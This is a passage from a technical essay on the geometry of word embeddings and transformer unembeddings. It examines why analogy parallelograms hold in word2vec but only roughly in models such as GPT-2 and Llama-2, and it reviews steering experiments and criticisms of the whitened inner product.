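In the simplest form of the model, every attribute has two equally common values. Two words occur together at the rate expected by chance, multiplied by one factor for each attribute. The factor is 1 + *s* if the words share the attribute's value and 1 − *s* if they don't, where the strength *s* lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between attributes. *King* and *queen* differ only in gender, so the royalty factor cancels, and for a male context word *c* the ratio p(c|*king*) / p(c|*queen*) is (1 + *s*) / (1 − *s*), using the strength for gender. The ratio for *man* and *woman* is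 the same, so the condition holds exactly.

Korchinski and colleagues get word vectors from the model by splitting its table of co-occurrence rates, each divided by the rate expected by chance, into patterns called eigenvectors. Keeping the *K* patterns with the largest weights, called eigenvalues, gives each word a vector of *K* numbers. Word2vec does something similar. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025) shows that a close approximation of word2vec's training learns independent directions one at a time.

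With only four words and two attributes, of strengths s₁ for royalty and s₂ for gender, the table has four patterns. The heaviest is the same for every word. The next two separate royal from common words and female from male ones, with weights proportional to s₁ and s₂. Apart from a common scale factor, these three patterns give

- *man*: (1, −√s₁, −√s₂)
- *woman*: (1, −√s₁, √s₂)
- *king*: (1, √s₁, −√s₂)
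- *queen*: (1, √s₁, √s₂)

which is an exact parallelogram. If royalty is the stronger attribute and we keep only two patterns, *king* and *queen* have the same vector.

The fourth pattern is the product of the two attributes. It is positive for *queen* and *man* and negative for *king* and *woman*, so including it breaks the parallelogram. Its weight is proportional to s₁s₂, which is smaller than either strength alone, so it ranks last. With more attributes, the product of two strong ones (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) can outweigh a single attribute of strength 0.3, which makes analogies that involve the weak attribute less accurate.

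Taking the logarithm of the table removes this problem. If both strengths are 0.5, the entry is 2.25 for two words that share both attributes, 0.75 if they share one, and 0.25 if they share neither. A gender mismatch therefore lowers the entry by 1.5 when royalty matches but by only 0.5 when it doesn't. On a logarithmic scale, both drops are log 3, or about 1.10. The logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum, so the product patterns disappear and analogies hold exactly whatever the strengths. The logarithm of this table is PMI, which word2vec approximates.

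The result also holds when many words are missing from the co-occurrence table and its entries are noisy. An attribute affects a word's co-occurrence with the entire vocabulary, so the weight of its pattern grows in proportion to the number of words, while that of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise, and analogies still worked well once the vectors had at least 12 numbers. Accuracy falls with very long vectors because the extra patterns are mostly noise.

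Korchinski and colleagues then built vectors from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words and tested them on the Google set with the nearest-neighbour test. As predicted, accuracy was higher with the logarithm of the ratios than with the raw ratios. Accuracy barely fell when they deleted the counts for the pairs that make up a relation, such as *king* with *queen* and *man* with *woman*. In the model, this is because other words carry the same information about gender.

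These checks support the model's predictions but don't directly test the assumption that attributes act independently. *Bee* in the table above is an exception that neither royalty nor gender explains. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that words with several meanings, such as *bank*, are also a complication.

### Relations that form circles and trees

For attributes that aren't binary, the co-occurrence counts can be perfectly regular without producing a parallelogram. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied the months of the year in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. They proved that this regularity places the months on a circle in the vector space (with smaller ripples in further dimensions), and they found such a circle in vectors trained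 on Wikipedia. On a circle, the step from January to February points the opposite way to the step from July to August, so no single offset can represent "next month", even in static vectors.

Karkada and colleagues took a table of co-occurrence counts for 25,000 words and removed every count of one month appearing with another. The months' vectors still formed a circle, because words such as *ski* and *beach* are also seasonal. The test left out *May*, which has other meanings. They found similar circles inside large language models, which suggests that co-occurrence counts still shape a transformer's vectors. However, their proofs cover only word embeddings, and a transformer's vectors also depend on context. When a prompt made clear that *May* meant the month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer.

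Two later papers extend the approach. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies it to WordNet, which arranges words in a tree from general to specific. The paper reports that average co-occurrence falls quickly towards the chance level as words get further apart in the tree. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) builds its word vectors from the same kind of table and treats symmetries in the counts more generally.

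### What a transformer lacks

The explanation for static vectors relies on single-word contexts, averages over a whole corpus, and vectors with few dimensions compared with the number of words in the vocabulary. A transformer doesn't use single-word contexts, only some of its vectors are corpus-wide averages, and its vectors are low-dimensional only in a looser sense.

Averaging matters because p(*crown*|*king*) combines every occurrence of *king* in the corpus, whether in a history book or a chess manual. A transformer's input embeddings and unembeddings keep some of this averaging, since every occurrence of a token in training can affect its vectors. Each hidden state belongs to one position in one text, so it does not average over the token's occurrences.

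Short vectors force training to keep the broad patterns and drop exceptions such as "queen bee". Mikolov and colleagues used vectors of 300 numbers for a vocabulary of 692,000 words, or one number for every 2,300 words. Llama-2-7B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers for 32,000 tokens, or one for every eight, which leaves more room for exceptions. But vector length alone probably doesn't explain the failures, because in the Wikipedia test by Korchinski and colleagues, accuracy with the logarithm levelled off rather than fell as the vectors grew longer.

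The derivation assumes single-word contexts, but Llama-2 predicts the next token from the whole preceding text. The ratios would therefore have to match for every possible text, which is a much stricter condition than matching for every context word. The recurrent networks of 2013 also used the whole preceding text, and their word vectors still answered up to 39.6% of the grammar questions. But those vectors were the equivalent of input embeddings, so the result is weak evidence about a transformer's output layer.

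## Why exact additivity at the output layer conflicts with predicting the next token

An exact parallelogram among a transformer's unembeddings would tie together the probabilities of its four words in every text. Suppose that

γ(*queen*) = γ(*king*) − γ(*man*) + γ(*woman*).

Logits are dot products with the final hidden state λ(x), so they add up in the same way:

logit(*queen*) = logit(*king*) − logit(*man*) + logit(*woman*).

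The log of a token's probability is its logit minus log Z(x), where Z(x), the softmax's normalising sum, is the same for all four words. Since the coefficients on the right (1, −1 and 1) sum to one, log Z(x) appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

P(*queen*|x) = P(*king*|x) · P(*woman*|x) / P(*man*|x).

Dividing both sides by P(*king*|x) gives

P(*queen*|x) / P(*king*|x) = P(*woman*|x) / P(*man*|x).

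If additivity is exact at the output layer, the odds of *queen* to *king* must equal the odds of *woman* to *man* after every possible text. This resembles the ratio condition for word2vec, with whole texts in place of single context words.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, prove a more general version that holds in both directions. Two offsets between unembeddings are parallel if and only if the log-odds of one pair are a fixed multiple β of the log-odds of the other pair in every text. If β is 1, the two pairs have equal odds. (This excludes any part of an offset that can't affect the probabilities.) A model's predictions therefore determine whether its unembeddings can form an exact parallelogram, and a difference between the two odds after even one text rules it out.

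The identity does not restrict the input embeddings of an untied model such as Llama-2. It does apply to the input embeddings of GPT-2, which is tied, meaning that it uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings.

### Checkmate the ___

After the text "To win at chess, checkmate the ___", a good model might give *king* a probability of 0.95 and *queen* 0.001. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) If the model's odds of *woman* to *man* are 0.5 in this context, an exact parallelogram forces *queen* to be half as probable as *king*. The two probabilities can't sum to more than 1, so P(*king*) can't exceed 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

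Training penalises a model by −ln P nats, where P is the probability it gave to the token that came next. When the next word is *king*, this loss is at least 0.41 nats if the parallelogram holds, compared with 0.05 nats if the model gives *king* a probability of 0.95.

The example relies on a weak assumption, that the ratio of *woman* to *man* stays at 0.5. Neither word is likely to follow "checkmate the", so the model can change their probabilities with little increase in loss. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.0002 for *man* and 0.0001 for *woman*. The best predictions that satisfy the identity raise *man* to 0.0003, cut *woman* to 0.0000003 and leave *king* and *queen* almost unchanged. The average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats. A model could therefore have an exact parallelogram and still predict the end of this sentence very well.

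### Texts in which both pairs are plausible

The cost is much higher when all the words involved matter to the prediction. *Father* and *mother* differ in the same way as *husband* and *wife*, so an exact parallelogram would make the odds of *mother* to *father* equal to the odds of *wife* to *husband*. In the text "She phoned her ___", those odds should be very different. The probabilities in the middle column are again invented, and the last column gives the predictions with the lowest average loss that satisfy the identity:

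| Word | Correct probability | Best with an exact parallelogram |
|---|---|---|
| *mother* | 0.200 | 0.105 |
| *father* | 0.070 | 0.165 |
| *husband* | 0.250 | 0.155 |
| *wife* | 0.005 | 0.100 |

The best compromise lowers the probabilities of *mother* and *husband* by 0.095 each and raises those of *father* and *wife* by the same amount. *Wife* becomes 20 times as likely as it should be, and *father* becomes more likely than *mother*. The average loss rises by 0.17 nats, about 350 times as much as in the chess example.

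The problem grows with the number of pairs that share the offset. If the offset from the male word to the female word were the same for *he* and *she*, *man* and *woman*, *father* and *mother*, *husband* and *wife*, and *king* and *queen*, its dot product with the hidden state would set the same odds for every pair. After "She phoned her", that dot product would have to be positive to favour *mother* over *father* and negative to favour *husband* over *wife*.

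Differences in word frequency also break the parallelogram, but more mildly. Suppose *king* is four times as common as *queen*, while *man* is only 1.5 times as common as *woman*. Even if a text gives equally strong evidence for the female word in both pairs, the odds of the female word over the male one will differ between the pairs by a factor of about 2.7. Word2vec avoids this because PMI divides out each word's frequency. A transformer could avoid it by adding a constant, called a bias, to each token's logit. BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, has these biases, but GPT-2 doesn't, and neither does the formula Park and colleagues give for Llama-2.

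A constant would not fix the *husband* and *wife* example, because the mismatch depends on the preceding text. After "She phoned her", the ratio of P(*mother*) · P(*husband*) to P(*father*) · P(*wife*) should be 143. If *husband* and *wife* swap probabilities after "He phoned his", the ratio should be 0.06.

### The same conflict in GPT-2's predictions

The argument so far is a derivation from the softmax formula that the parallelogram can't be exact if the predictions are accurate. In the closest published argument, *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, Chang and McCallum (2022) start from the parallelogram and infer that the predictions must sometimes be wrong.

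They expect *queen* − *king* = *woman* − *man* to hold roughly in GPT-2's output vectors for the same reason as in word2vec. Their example is a jester who debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first and then "decided on the ___". The next word should be *woman* or *king*. These two are on one diagonal of the parallelogram, with *queen* and *man* on the other, and an exact parallelogram makes the logits on each diagonal add up to the same total:

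logit(*king*) + logit(*woman*) = logit(*queen*) + logit(*man*).

*King* and *woman* therefore can't both rank above *queen* and *man*. If *king* and *woman* should each have a probability of 0.5, the model does best by giving all four words 0.25, which raises its loss by 0.69 nats. Pairs along an edge of the analogy parallelogram, such as *king* and *queen*, don't have this problem.

A longer hidden state doesn't help, so this problem differs from the original softmax bottleneck, which *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) traced to hidden states with too few numbers to produce every distribution over a large vocabulary. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the original bottleneck still restricts models to some extent in practice.

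Chang and McCallum also cover parallelograms that are nearly exact. If the fourth word misses its corner by a small vector ε, the two diagonal totals differ by λ(x) · ε, which is at most the length of the hidden state times the length of ε. If those lengths are 20 and 0.01, the totals differ by at most 0.2. The model could then rank *king* and *woman* on top, but only by a small margin.

To test this, they built sentences from the Google analogy set in which either of two words could come next. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on some word pairs and tested it on others, keeping the output vectors fixed. They compared the standard output layer with a mixture of three softmaxes, which derives three vectors from each hidden state, so that one can point towards *king* and another towards *woman*. The results are perplexities, or e raised to the average loss, so lower is better:

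| Relation | Diagonal pairs, standard | Diagonal pairs, mixture | Edge pairs, standard | Edge pairs, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 3.30 | 2.18 | 2.42 | 2.26 |
| Capitals, worldwide | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 1.70 |
| Cities and states | 2.25 | 1.85 | 2.26 | 2.04 |
| Family words | 2.95 | 2.82 | 2.38 | 2.27 |

For well-known capitals, the mixture helps far more on diagonal pairs than on edge pairs, as expected. The pattern is weakest for family words, the category closest to *king* and *queen*, where the mixture reduces perplexity by about 5% on both kinds of pair. The standard layer's difficulty with diagonal family pairs may therefore have other causes. A stronger variant, which also uses hidden states from earlier positions and layers, reduced perplexity to 2.52 on diagonal family pairs and 2.16 on edge family pairs.

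One of their examples also shows that GPT-2's parallelogram isn't exact. In it, the speaker has been to Paris and Germany and loves one of them more, "which is ___". The standard model gave *Paris* 0.893, *France* 0.045 and *Germany* 0.033. An exact parallelogram would require P(*Paris*) · P(*Germany*) to equal P(*France*) · P(*Berlin*). The first product is 0.029. *Berlin* was not in the top three, so the second is at most 0.0015, about a twentieth of the first. Even with this departure from the parallelogram, the model didn't predict the even split between *Paris* and *Germany* that the sentence called for. With 0.01 each for *France* and *Berlin*, that split would make the first product about 2,400 times the second.

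On ordinary text, this conflict worsens prediction only slightly overall. Chang and McCallum's full method, which combines several softmaxes with other changes, reduced GPT-2 Small's perplexity on a large collection of web pages from 18.72 to 18.29, or about 0.02 nats per token. The gain was three times as large in the 10% of texts where the method predicted several dissimilar words (0.065 nats against 0.021). These figures include every kind of interference between words, so analogies can account for only part of the gain.

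Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*, tried a remedy that needs less computation. They used one vector to score the words that had already appeared in the text and another to score the rest of the vocabulary. In the jester sentence, *king* and *woman* have appeared but *queen* and *man* have not, so the scores of the first pair no longer have to add up to the same total as those of the second. With this change, perplexity on web text fell from 18.74 to 18.48. They also report that GPT-3.5, a much larger model, still had the bottleneck to some degree.

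Larger models don't reliably avoid these near-dependencies. Chang and McCallum measured how close sets of output vectors were to being linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero, as it is in a parallelogram. In five models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the vectors for words from analogies were closer to linear dependence than those for random words. But so were the vectors for groups of similar words, so the result isn't specific evidence of parallelograms.

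### What the training loss requires

The examples above use invented probabilities for single sentences. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) works out what next-token training requires of the vectors across a whole set of training texts. Thrampoulidis (2024), a coauthor, illustrates the setting in a lecture with the text "Vancouver is famous for its ___". In his example, *rain* follows 40% of the time and *mountains* 10%, while *sun* and *affordability* never do.

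As the loss approaches its minimum, the difference in logits between two words that do follow a text must approach the log of their odds in the data, so *rain* must end up ln 4, or about 1.39, above *mountains*. The logits of words that never follow the text must fall further and further below those of words that do. The loss doesn't determine the odds between two words that never follow, such as *sun* and *affordability*. This weakened the chess example, where *man* and *woman* could take almost any odds.

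Applying these conditions to *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* shows which texts are compatible with an exact parallelogram:

| Words that follow the text in the data | Is an exact parallelogram possible? |
|---|---|
| One, such as *king* | Yes |
| Two on an edge, such as *king* and *queen* | Yes |
| Two on a diagonal, such as *king* and *woman* | No |
| Three | No |
| All four | Only if the odds match |

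If *king*, *queen* and *man* can follow a text but *woman* can't, for example, the odds of *queen* to *king* stay above zero while the odds of *woman* to *man* must shrink towards zero. One such text rules out an exact parallelogram at the minimum of the training loss.

Large models never reach this minimum, and the theory makes assumptions that don't fit them. It assumes that each text's hidden state can be chosen freely and that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has entries, but Llama-2-7B's vectors have far fewer. Zhao and colleagues mainly tested the theory on a four-layer transformer with a 104-word vocabulary, 128-dimensional vectors and about 400 distinct texts. In a real corpus, most long texts occur only once, so only one word ever follows each of them. The table applies to a large model only because the model has to treat similar texts alike to predict the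 next word in new ones.

### Words that compete for the same slot

A looser version of the argument says that *king* and *queen* compete for the same slots in sentences, so training must push their output vectors apart to distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues' results support this only in an artificial case. If every possible set of, say, three words follows exactly one text, the word vectors all have the same length and are as far apart as possible, with equal angles between them. The analogy then disappears entirely. All dot products between different words are equal, so

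(*queen* − *king*) · (*woman* − *man*) = 0,

and the two offsets are at right angles.

In that case, however, every pair of words shares the same number of slots, which isn't true of any language. For more realistic data, Zhao and colleagues propose an approximation in which the similarity of two word vectors depends on how many texts both words can follow. The texts that both *king* and *queen* can follow therefore bring their vectors closer together, and training has to separate them only to the extent that some texts allow one word and not the other.

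An invented example with five slots shows what this does to the offsets. A 1 means that the word can fill the slot:

| Slot | *king* | *queen* | *man* | *woman* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the ___ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| He is the ___ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She is the ___ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An old ___ crossed the road | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Checkmate the ___ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the approximation, using each word's column as its vector gives the same angles between offsets. The offsets *queen* − *king* and *woman* − *man* are identical without the chess slot, but their cosine is 0.82 when it is included. With ten slots like "He is the" and ten like "She is the", the chess slot would matter less and the cosine would rise to 0.98, but the offsets would still not be equal.

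The parallelogram fails in the chess slot. The approximation gives the same logit to every word that can't fill a slot, so *man* and *woman* have equal logits after "checkmate the". The parallelogram requires *woman* to have a much lower logit than *man* there. The loss alone would allow a solution that keeps the parallelogram, but if the approximation is right, training doesn't find it.

The table of slots has the same role as co-occurrence counts in word2vec. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) centres the same kind of table, breaks it down into its main patterns of variation, and finds that these correspond to concepts in language. Next-token training can therefore produce directions for concepts such as gender much as word2vec does, even without negative sampling.

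### Room for a shared direction

If the offsets are exactly parallel but differ in length, the model has slightly more freedom. By Marconato and colleagues' result, the odds of *queen* to *king* must then equal the odds of *woman* to *man* raised to a fixed power β. With β = 10, the chess example works without adjusting *man* and *woman*, because 0.5 to the tenth power is about 0.001. But β must be the same in every text, and it must be positive if the offsets share a direction from male to female. The model then cannot make *woman* more likely than *man* in a text where *king* is more likely than *queen*, as the jester sentence requires. "She phoned her ___" rules out exactly parallel offsets for *father*–*mother* and *husband*–*wife* for the same reason.

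What accurate prediction does allow is a direction that the pairs share only roughly. Each offset can combine a shared part *o* with a part *e* of its own:

γ(*queen*) − γ(*king*) = α*o* + *e*.

The log-odds of *queen* to *king* are then α λ(x) · *o* + λ(x) · *e*. The first term moves all the male–female pairs together, and the second lets the chess text lower the odds of *queen* without affecting those of *woman*. If each pair's own part is as long as the shared part, and all these parts are at right angles to one another, the offsets of two pairs have a cosine of 0.5. By Fournier and colleagues' condition for equal-length vectors, *queen* starts to rank above *king* at that value.

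Park and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B show pairs moving together in this way. They took the final hidden state for the text "Long live the", for which the model's most likely next word was *king*, and added increasing amounts of a male-to-female vector. *Queen* rose to first place and *king* dropped out of the top five. At the largest amount, the top five were *queen*, *Queen*, *lady*, *woman* and *women*. Adding the vector had also raised female words other than *queen*, although they hardly fit the text.

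The conflict with prediction rules out exact additivity as a general rule for unembeddings, but it doesn't determine how large the pair-specific parts must be. It can't by itself explain why a transformer would do worse on analogies than word2vec, whose offsets also differ a good deal between pairs. A model's predictions don't determine how far its unembeddings depart from additivity either. Park and colleagues point out that stretching all the unembeddings along some direction, while shrinking the hidden states to compensate, leaves every probability unchanged. Exactly parallel offsets stay parallel under this change, but the angle between two roughly parallel ones can grow or shrink. Two models with identical predictions could therefore get different scores on the same analogy test.

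## Llama-2's output vectors: a shared direction without a parallelogram

Unembeddings cannot form exact parallelograms as a general rule if the model predicts accurately, but the offsets between related pairs can still point in roughly the same direction. Park and colleagues tested for this in Llama-2-7B by measuring how well these offsets align with a common direction. They did not run a nearest-neighbour test, so their paper has no analogy accuracy to compare with word2vec's.

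### Pairs that differ in one respect

Park and colleagues define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. The second word is what the output would have been if only that concept had changed. *Man* and *woman* are a pair for male⇒female, and so are *king* and *queen*. *King* and the French word *roi* are a pair for English⇒French. Two concepts are "causally separable" if each can change without the other. Gender and language are separable, since *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because changing a word into French leaves no English word to change into Russian.

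Their definition requires the offsets of a concept's pairs to share a direction but allows them to differ in length. In the toy model with two numbers per word, suppose *man* is at (1, −2), *woman* at (1, 2), *king* at (4, −2) and *queen* at (4, 5). The offset from *man* to *woman* is then (0, 4), and the offset from *king* to *queen* is (0, 7).

A pair's log-odds scale with the length of its offset. If the second number in the toy model's hidden state is 0.5, the log-odds are 2 for *woman* over *man* and 3.5 for *queen* over *king*. The odds are therefore about 7 to 1 and 33 to 1, whereas an exact parallelogram would make the two odds equal.

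### Testing 27 concepts

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts with 641 word pairs in total. They describe 22 of the concepts as coming from BATS. Four more are translations between languages, and the last pairs common words with rarer synonyms, such as *bad* and *terrible*. According to their appendix, however, only 18 of the word lists come from BATS. ChatGPT-4 generated eight of the others, and the list of capitals comes from a separate file.

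The number of pairs varies widely:

| Concept | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Singular⇒plural | *album*, *albums* | 63 |
| Verb⇒past tense | *accept*, *accepted* | 47 |
| English⇒French | *April*, *avril* | 46 |
| Thing⇒colour | *ant*, *black* | 21 |
| Country⇒capital | *Austria*, *Vienna* | 15 |
| Thing⇒part | *bus*, *seats* | 13 |
| Male⇒female | *actor*, *actress* | 11 |
| Pronoun⇒possessive | *he*, *his* | 4 |

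Many lists are short because both words in a pair had to be single tokens. Llama-2 splits *princess* into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding of its own. Some single tokens are also pieces of other words. The French word *est* is a piece of *estuary*, so its vector serves both uses. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this adds a lot of noise.

For each pair, they averaged the offsets of all the other pairs in the concept and scaled the result to length 1. They then measured how far the remaining pair's offset extends in that direction. Leaving the pair out matters because an offset always aligns somewhat with an average that includes it. For comparison, they measured 100,000 random word pairs the same way.

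For every concept except thing⇒part, related pairs extended much further in the concept's direction than random pairs did. But random pairs are a weaker baseline than the shuffled pairs that Fournier and colleagues used for word2vec. Park, Choe and Veitch's poster, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, compares *Cairo* − *Egypt* with random offsets such as *volcano* − *wrote*, not with shuffled ones such as *Cairo* − *Japan*.

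Repeated words may also have helped some concepts pass the test. There are few common colour words, so the 21 thing⇒colour pairs almost certainly repeat some. If *black* occurs in several pairs, leaving one out still leaves *black* in the average, so the left-out pair will align with the average partly because they share that word. Parts of things are more varied, which may be why thing⇒colour passed and thing⇒part did not.

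### Why the ordinary dot product is arbitrary

Measuring alignment requires an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is the usual choice, but a language model's predictions give no reason to prefer it. Stretching the unembeddings and shrinking the hidden states to compensate is one example of a change that leaves every probability the same. More generally, Park and colleagues consider replacing every unembedding and hidden state with

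g(y) = Aγ(y) + β and l(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x),

where A is any invertible matrix, A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse, and β is any fixed vector. The matrix cancels in the dot product of l(x) and g(y). The vector β adds the same amount to every token's logit, which the softmax ignores. The training loss therefore stays the same too, whatever happens to the angles between words.

In the toy model, suppose we multiply the first number of every unembedding by 4 and divide the first number of every hidden state by 4. *King* − *man* + *woman* moves from (4, 2) to (16, 2). If *monarch*, which is royal but neither male nor female, starts at (4, 0), the nearest-neighbour test gives a different answer after the change:

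| Word | Original vector | Cosine to computed point | Stretched vector | Cosine to computed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *queen* | (4, 5) | 0.91 | (16, 5) | 0.98 |
| *monarch* | (4, 0) | 0.89 | (16, 0) | 0.99 |

*Queen* wins before the stretch and *monarch* wins after it, although the two models make identical predictions.

An exact parallelogram would have stayed a parallelogram after the stretch. If *queen* had started at (4, 2), it would have moved to (16, 2), the same place as the computed point. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. Equal offsets stay equal under any invertible linear transformation, but cosines are only guaranteed to stay the same under rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling.

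If *queen* isn't the nearest word to king − man + woman, the four words don't form an exact parallelogram, because in an exact one *queen* would lie at that point. But the test doesn't measure how far the words are from forming one. A near miss can pass or fail depending on how the vectors are stretched, so a low analogy score may be partly an artefact of the ordinary dot product.

One objection is that training produces a particular set of vectors, and their angles are real facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but argue that researchers should show that such angles are stable across training runs before drawing conclusions about more than one run.

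### An inner product based on the vocabulary

To choose an inner product, Park and colleagues require causally separable concepts to be at right angles. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept says little about the value of a separable one. Knowing that a word is French, for example, hardly helps to guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. From these conditions they derive a family of inner products and use the simplest:

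⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, which describes how widely the vocabulary spreads in each direction. Using its inverse is equivalent to rescaling the vectors so that the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction ("whitening") and then taking the ordinary dot product.

This makes the result independent of the arbitrary matrix A. Stretching the toy model's first number by 4 also makes the vocabulary spread four times as widely in that direction, and whitening cancels the stretch. In symbols, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and

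(Au)ᵀ (A Cov(γ) Aᵀ)⁻¹ (Av) = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

The choice isn't unique, though, because the derivation leaves one positive number free for each dimension, or 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and don't claim a principled reason for doing so.

The ordinary dot product worked better in Llama-2 than Park and colleagues had expected. Under it, most separable concepts were already nearly at right angles to each other. The main exception was the direction from common to rare words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts under the dot product but not under their new inner product. In Gemma-2B, a Google model with tied embeddings, only the new inner product separated the concepts. The choice of inner product may therefore distort analogy scores less in Llama-2 than in some other models, but Park and colleagues did not test whether their inner product improves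 those scores.

### How parallel the offsets are

Related pairs can stand out clearly from random ones even if their offsets are far from parallel. With the whitened vectors, the projection of random offsets onto any fixed direction has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The offsets are typically about 90 long because they span 4,096 dimensions. An offset of that length with a projection of 9 onto the concept's direction would be more than six standard deviations above the random mean, but its cosine with that direction would be only 0.1.

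Park and colleagues' histograms show only how far each offset extends in the concept's direction, so they don't establish how parallel the offsets are. The offsets between related words are probably shorter than those between random words, which would make their cosines higher.

Two offsets are also usually less similar to each other than to their shared direction. If each has a cosine of 0.5 with that direction and they have nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is only 0.25. By Fournier and colleagues' condition for vectors of equal length, *queen* ranks above *king* only if the offsets have a cosine above 0.5 with each other, which would require each to have a cosine above about 0.71 with the shared direction. Word pairs can therefore give a clear result in the alignment test and still fail the nearest-neighbour test completely.

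### Moving from *king* to *queen*

The directions also affect what the model predicts, as in the "Long live the" example. To make the vector that they added to the final hidden state, Park and colleagues multiplied the male⇒female direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹. They also tried it on other texts for which the model's first choice was *king*. The table shows the most likely next token for three texts as the amount added increases:

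| Text | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | *king* | *Queen* | *queen* | *queen* | *queen* |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | *king* | *king* | *em* | *queen* | *queen* |
| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | *king* | *king* | *her* | *woman* | *woman* |

The token *em* can begin *emperor*. After "Long live the", *queen* was already ahead of *king* at 0.1. In the last text, *queen* never rose above second place.

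The log-odds of *queen* over *king* rise by the same amount in every text. The rise equals the amount added times how far the offset *queen* − *king* extends in the concept's direction, which is what the alignment test measures. The rise therefore follows from the alignment and is not separate evidence for it. The average that defines the direction probably also includes *king* and *queen*, since Park and colleagues use them as an example of a male–female pair.

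The intervention does show that the direction is selective. It raised the odds of *queen* over *king* but barely changed the odds of capitalized *King* over *king*. In a separate test, the French⇒Spanish direction distinguished French from Spanish Wikipedia passages by their hidden states, while the male⇒female direction did not.

Later work by the same group, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), describes a limit to this selectivity. Stable log-odds between two words don't guarantee stable probabilities, because the softmax also depends on every other word. When the group used vector addition to shift Gemma-3-4B's output from verbs to their third-person forms (*maintain* to *maintains*), unrelated words such as *to* gained probability along the way.

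Their alternative uses the covariance of the unembeddings weighted by the model's current predictions, so the geometry changes from text to text. This method better preserved the probabilities of unrelated words. They conclude that a single flat geometry can't capture how hidden states represent meaning, a limit that also applies to the 2023 inner product.

### Right angles that appear by default

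The most direct published criticism concerns the claim that unrelated concepts are at right angles. In the 2023 paper, most of the 27 concept directions were nearly at right angles to one another under the new inner product. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), extended the idea to categories. For example, making a text more likely to mention an animal shouldn't change the relative odds of mammals and birds, so the animal direction should be at right angles to the direction from mammals to birds. In Gemma-2B, the two were roughly at right angles.

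Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern where it had no reason to appear. They applied the follow-up's code to Gemma with three changes:

- They replaced the animal categories with emotions. Words for joy clustered around zero on the sadness axis, although joy and sadness are opposites and should fall on opposite sides.
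- They made up categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. These gave right angles too.
- They replaced the trained unembeddings with random ones, and the pattern remained.

Their explanation is that whitening pushes word vectors towards being perpendicular, and that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically only about 0.02. If a model had as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make every token's vector perpendicular to every other. For any three of these vectors *a*, *b* and *c* of equal length, the difference between *a* and the average (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3 would then be perpendicular to that average. A made-up category containing the three tokens would therefore fit the theory as well as a real one.

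The version of the follow-up published in 2025 doesn't cite this criticism, but it includes controls for the same problem. Park and colleagues compared each category with a randomly chosen parent instead of its real one, and the cosines were far from zero, so having many dimensions isn't enough to put everything at right angles. The right angles remained when they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, which they acknowledge can happen simply because every word in a subcategory also belongs to its parent. They then estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, and the right angles remained with the real unembeddings but not with the shuffled ones.

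These controls support the claim about categories and subcategories, but they don't explain the result for joy and sadness or cover the 27 concepts from 2023. Nearly right angles between those concepts are weak evidence that the model keeps them separate. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the same inner product for concepts in two languages and treats values near zero as a sign of approximate separability, so the objection applies there too.

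Park and colleagues also found, as their theory predicts, that related concepts, such as different verb forms, were not at right angles. But some of this overlap may come from shared words, since *adding* appears in their examples for three of the verb concepts. Even if *add*, *adds* and *adding* were at right angles and equally long, the offsets *adds* − *add* and *adding* − *add* would have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract *add*.

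The criticism does not explain the shared directions. Random offsets in 4,096 dimensions should be nearly at right angles to a concept's direction, so the offsets of related pairs are unlikely to align with it by chance. Golechha and colleagues did not repeat the alignment test on Llama-2.

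## Input embeddings: country and capital pairs, and the problem of split words

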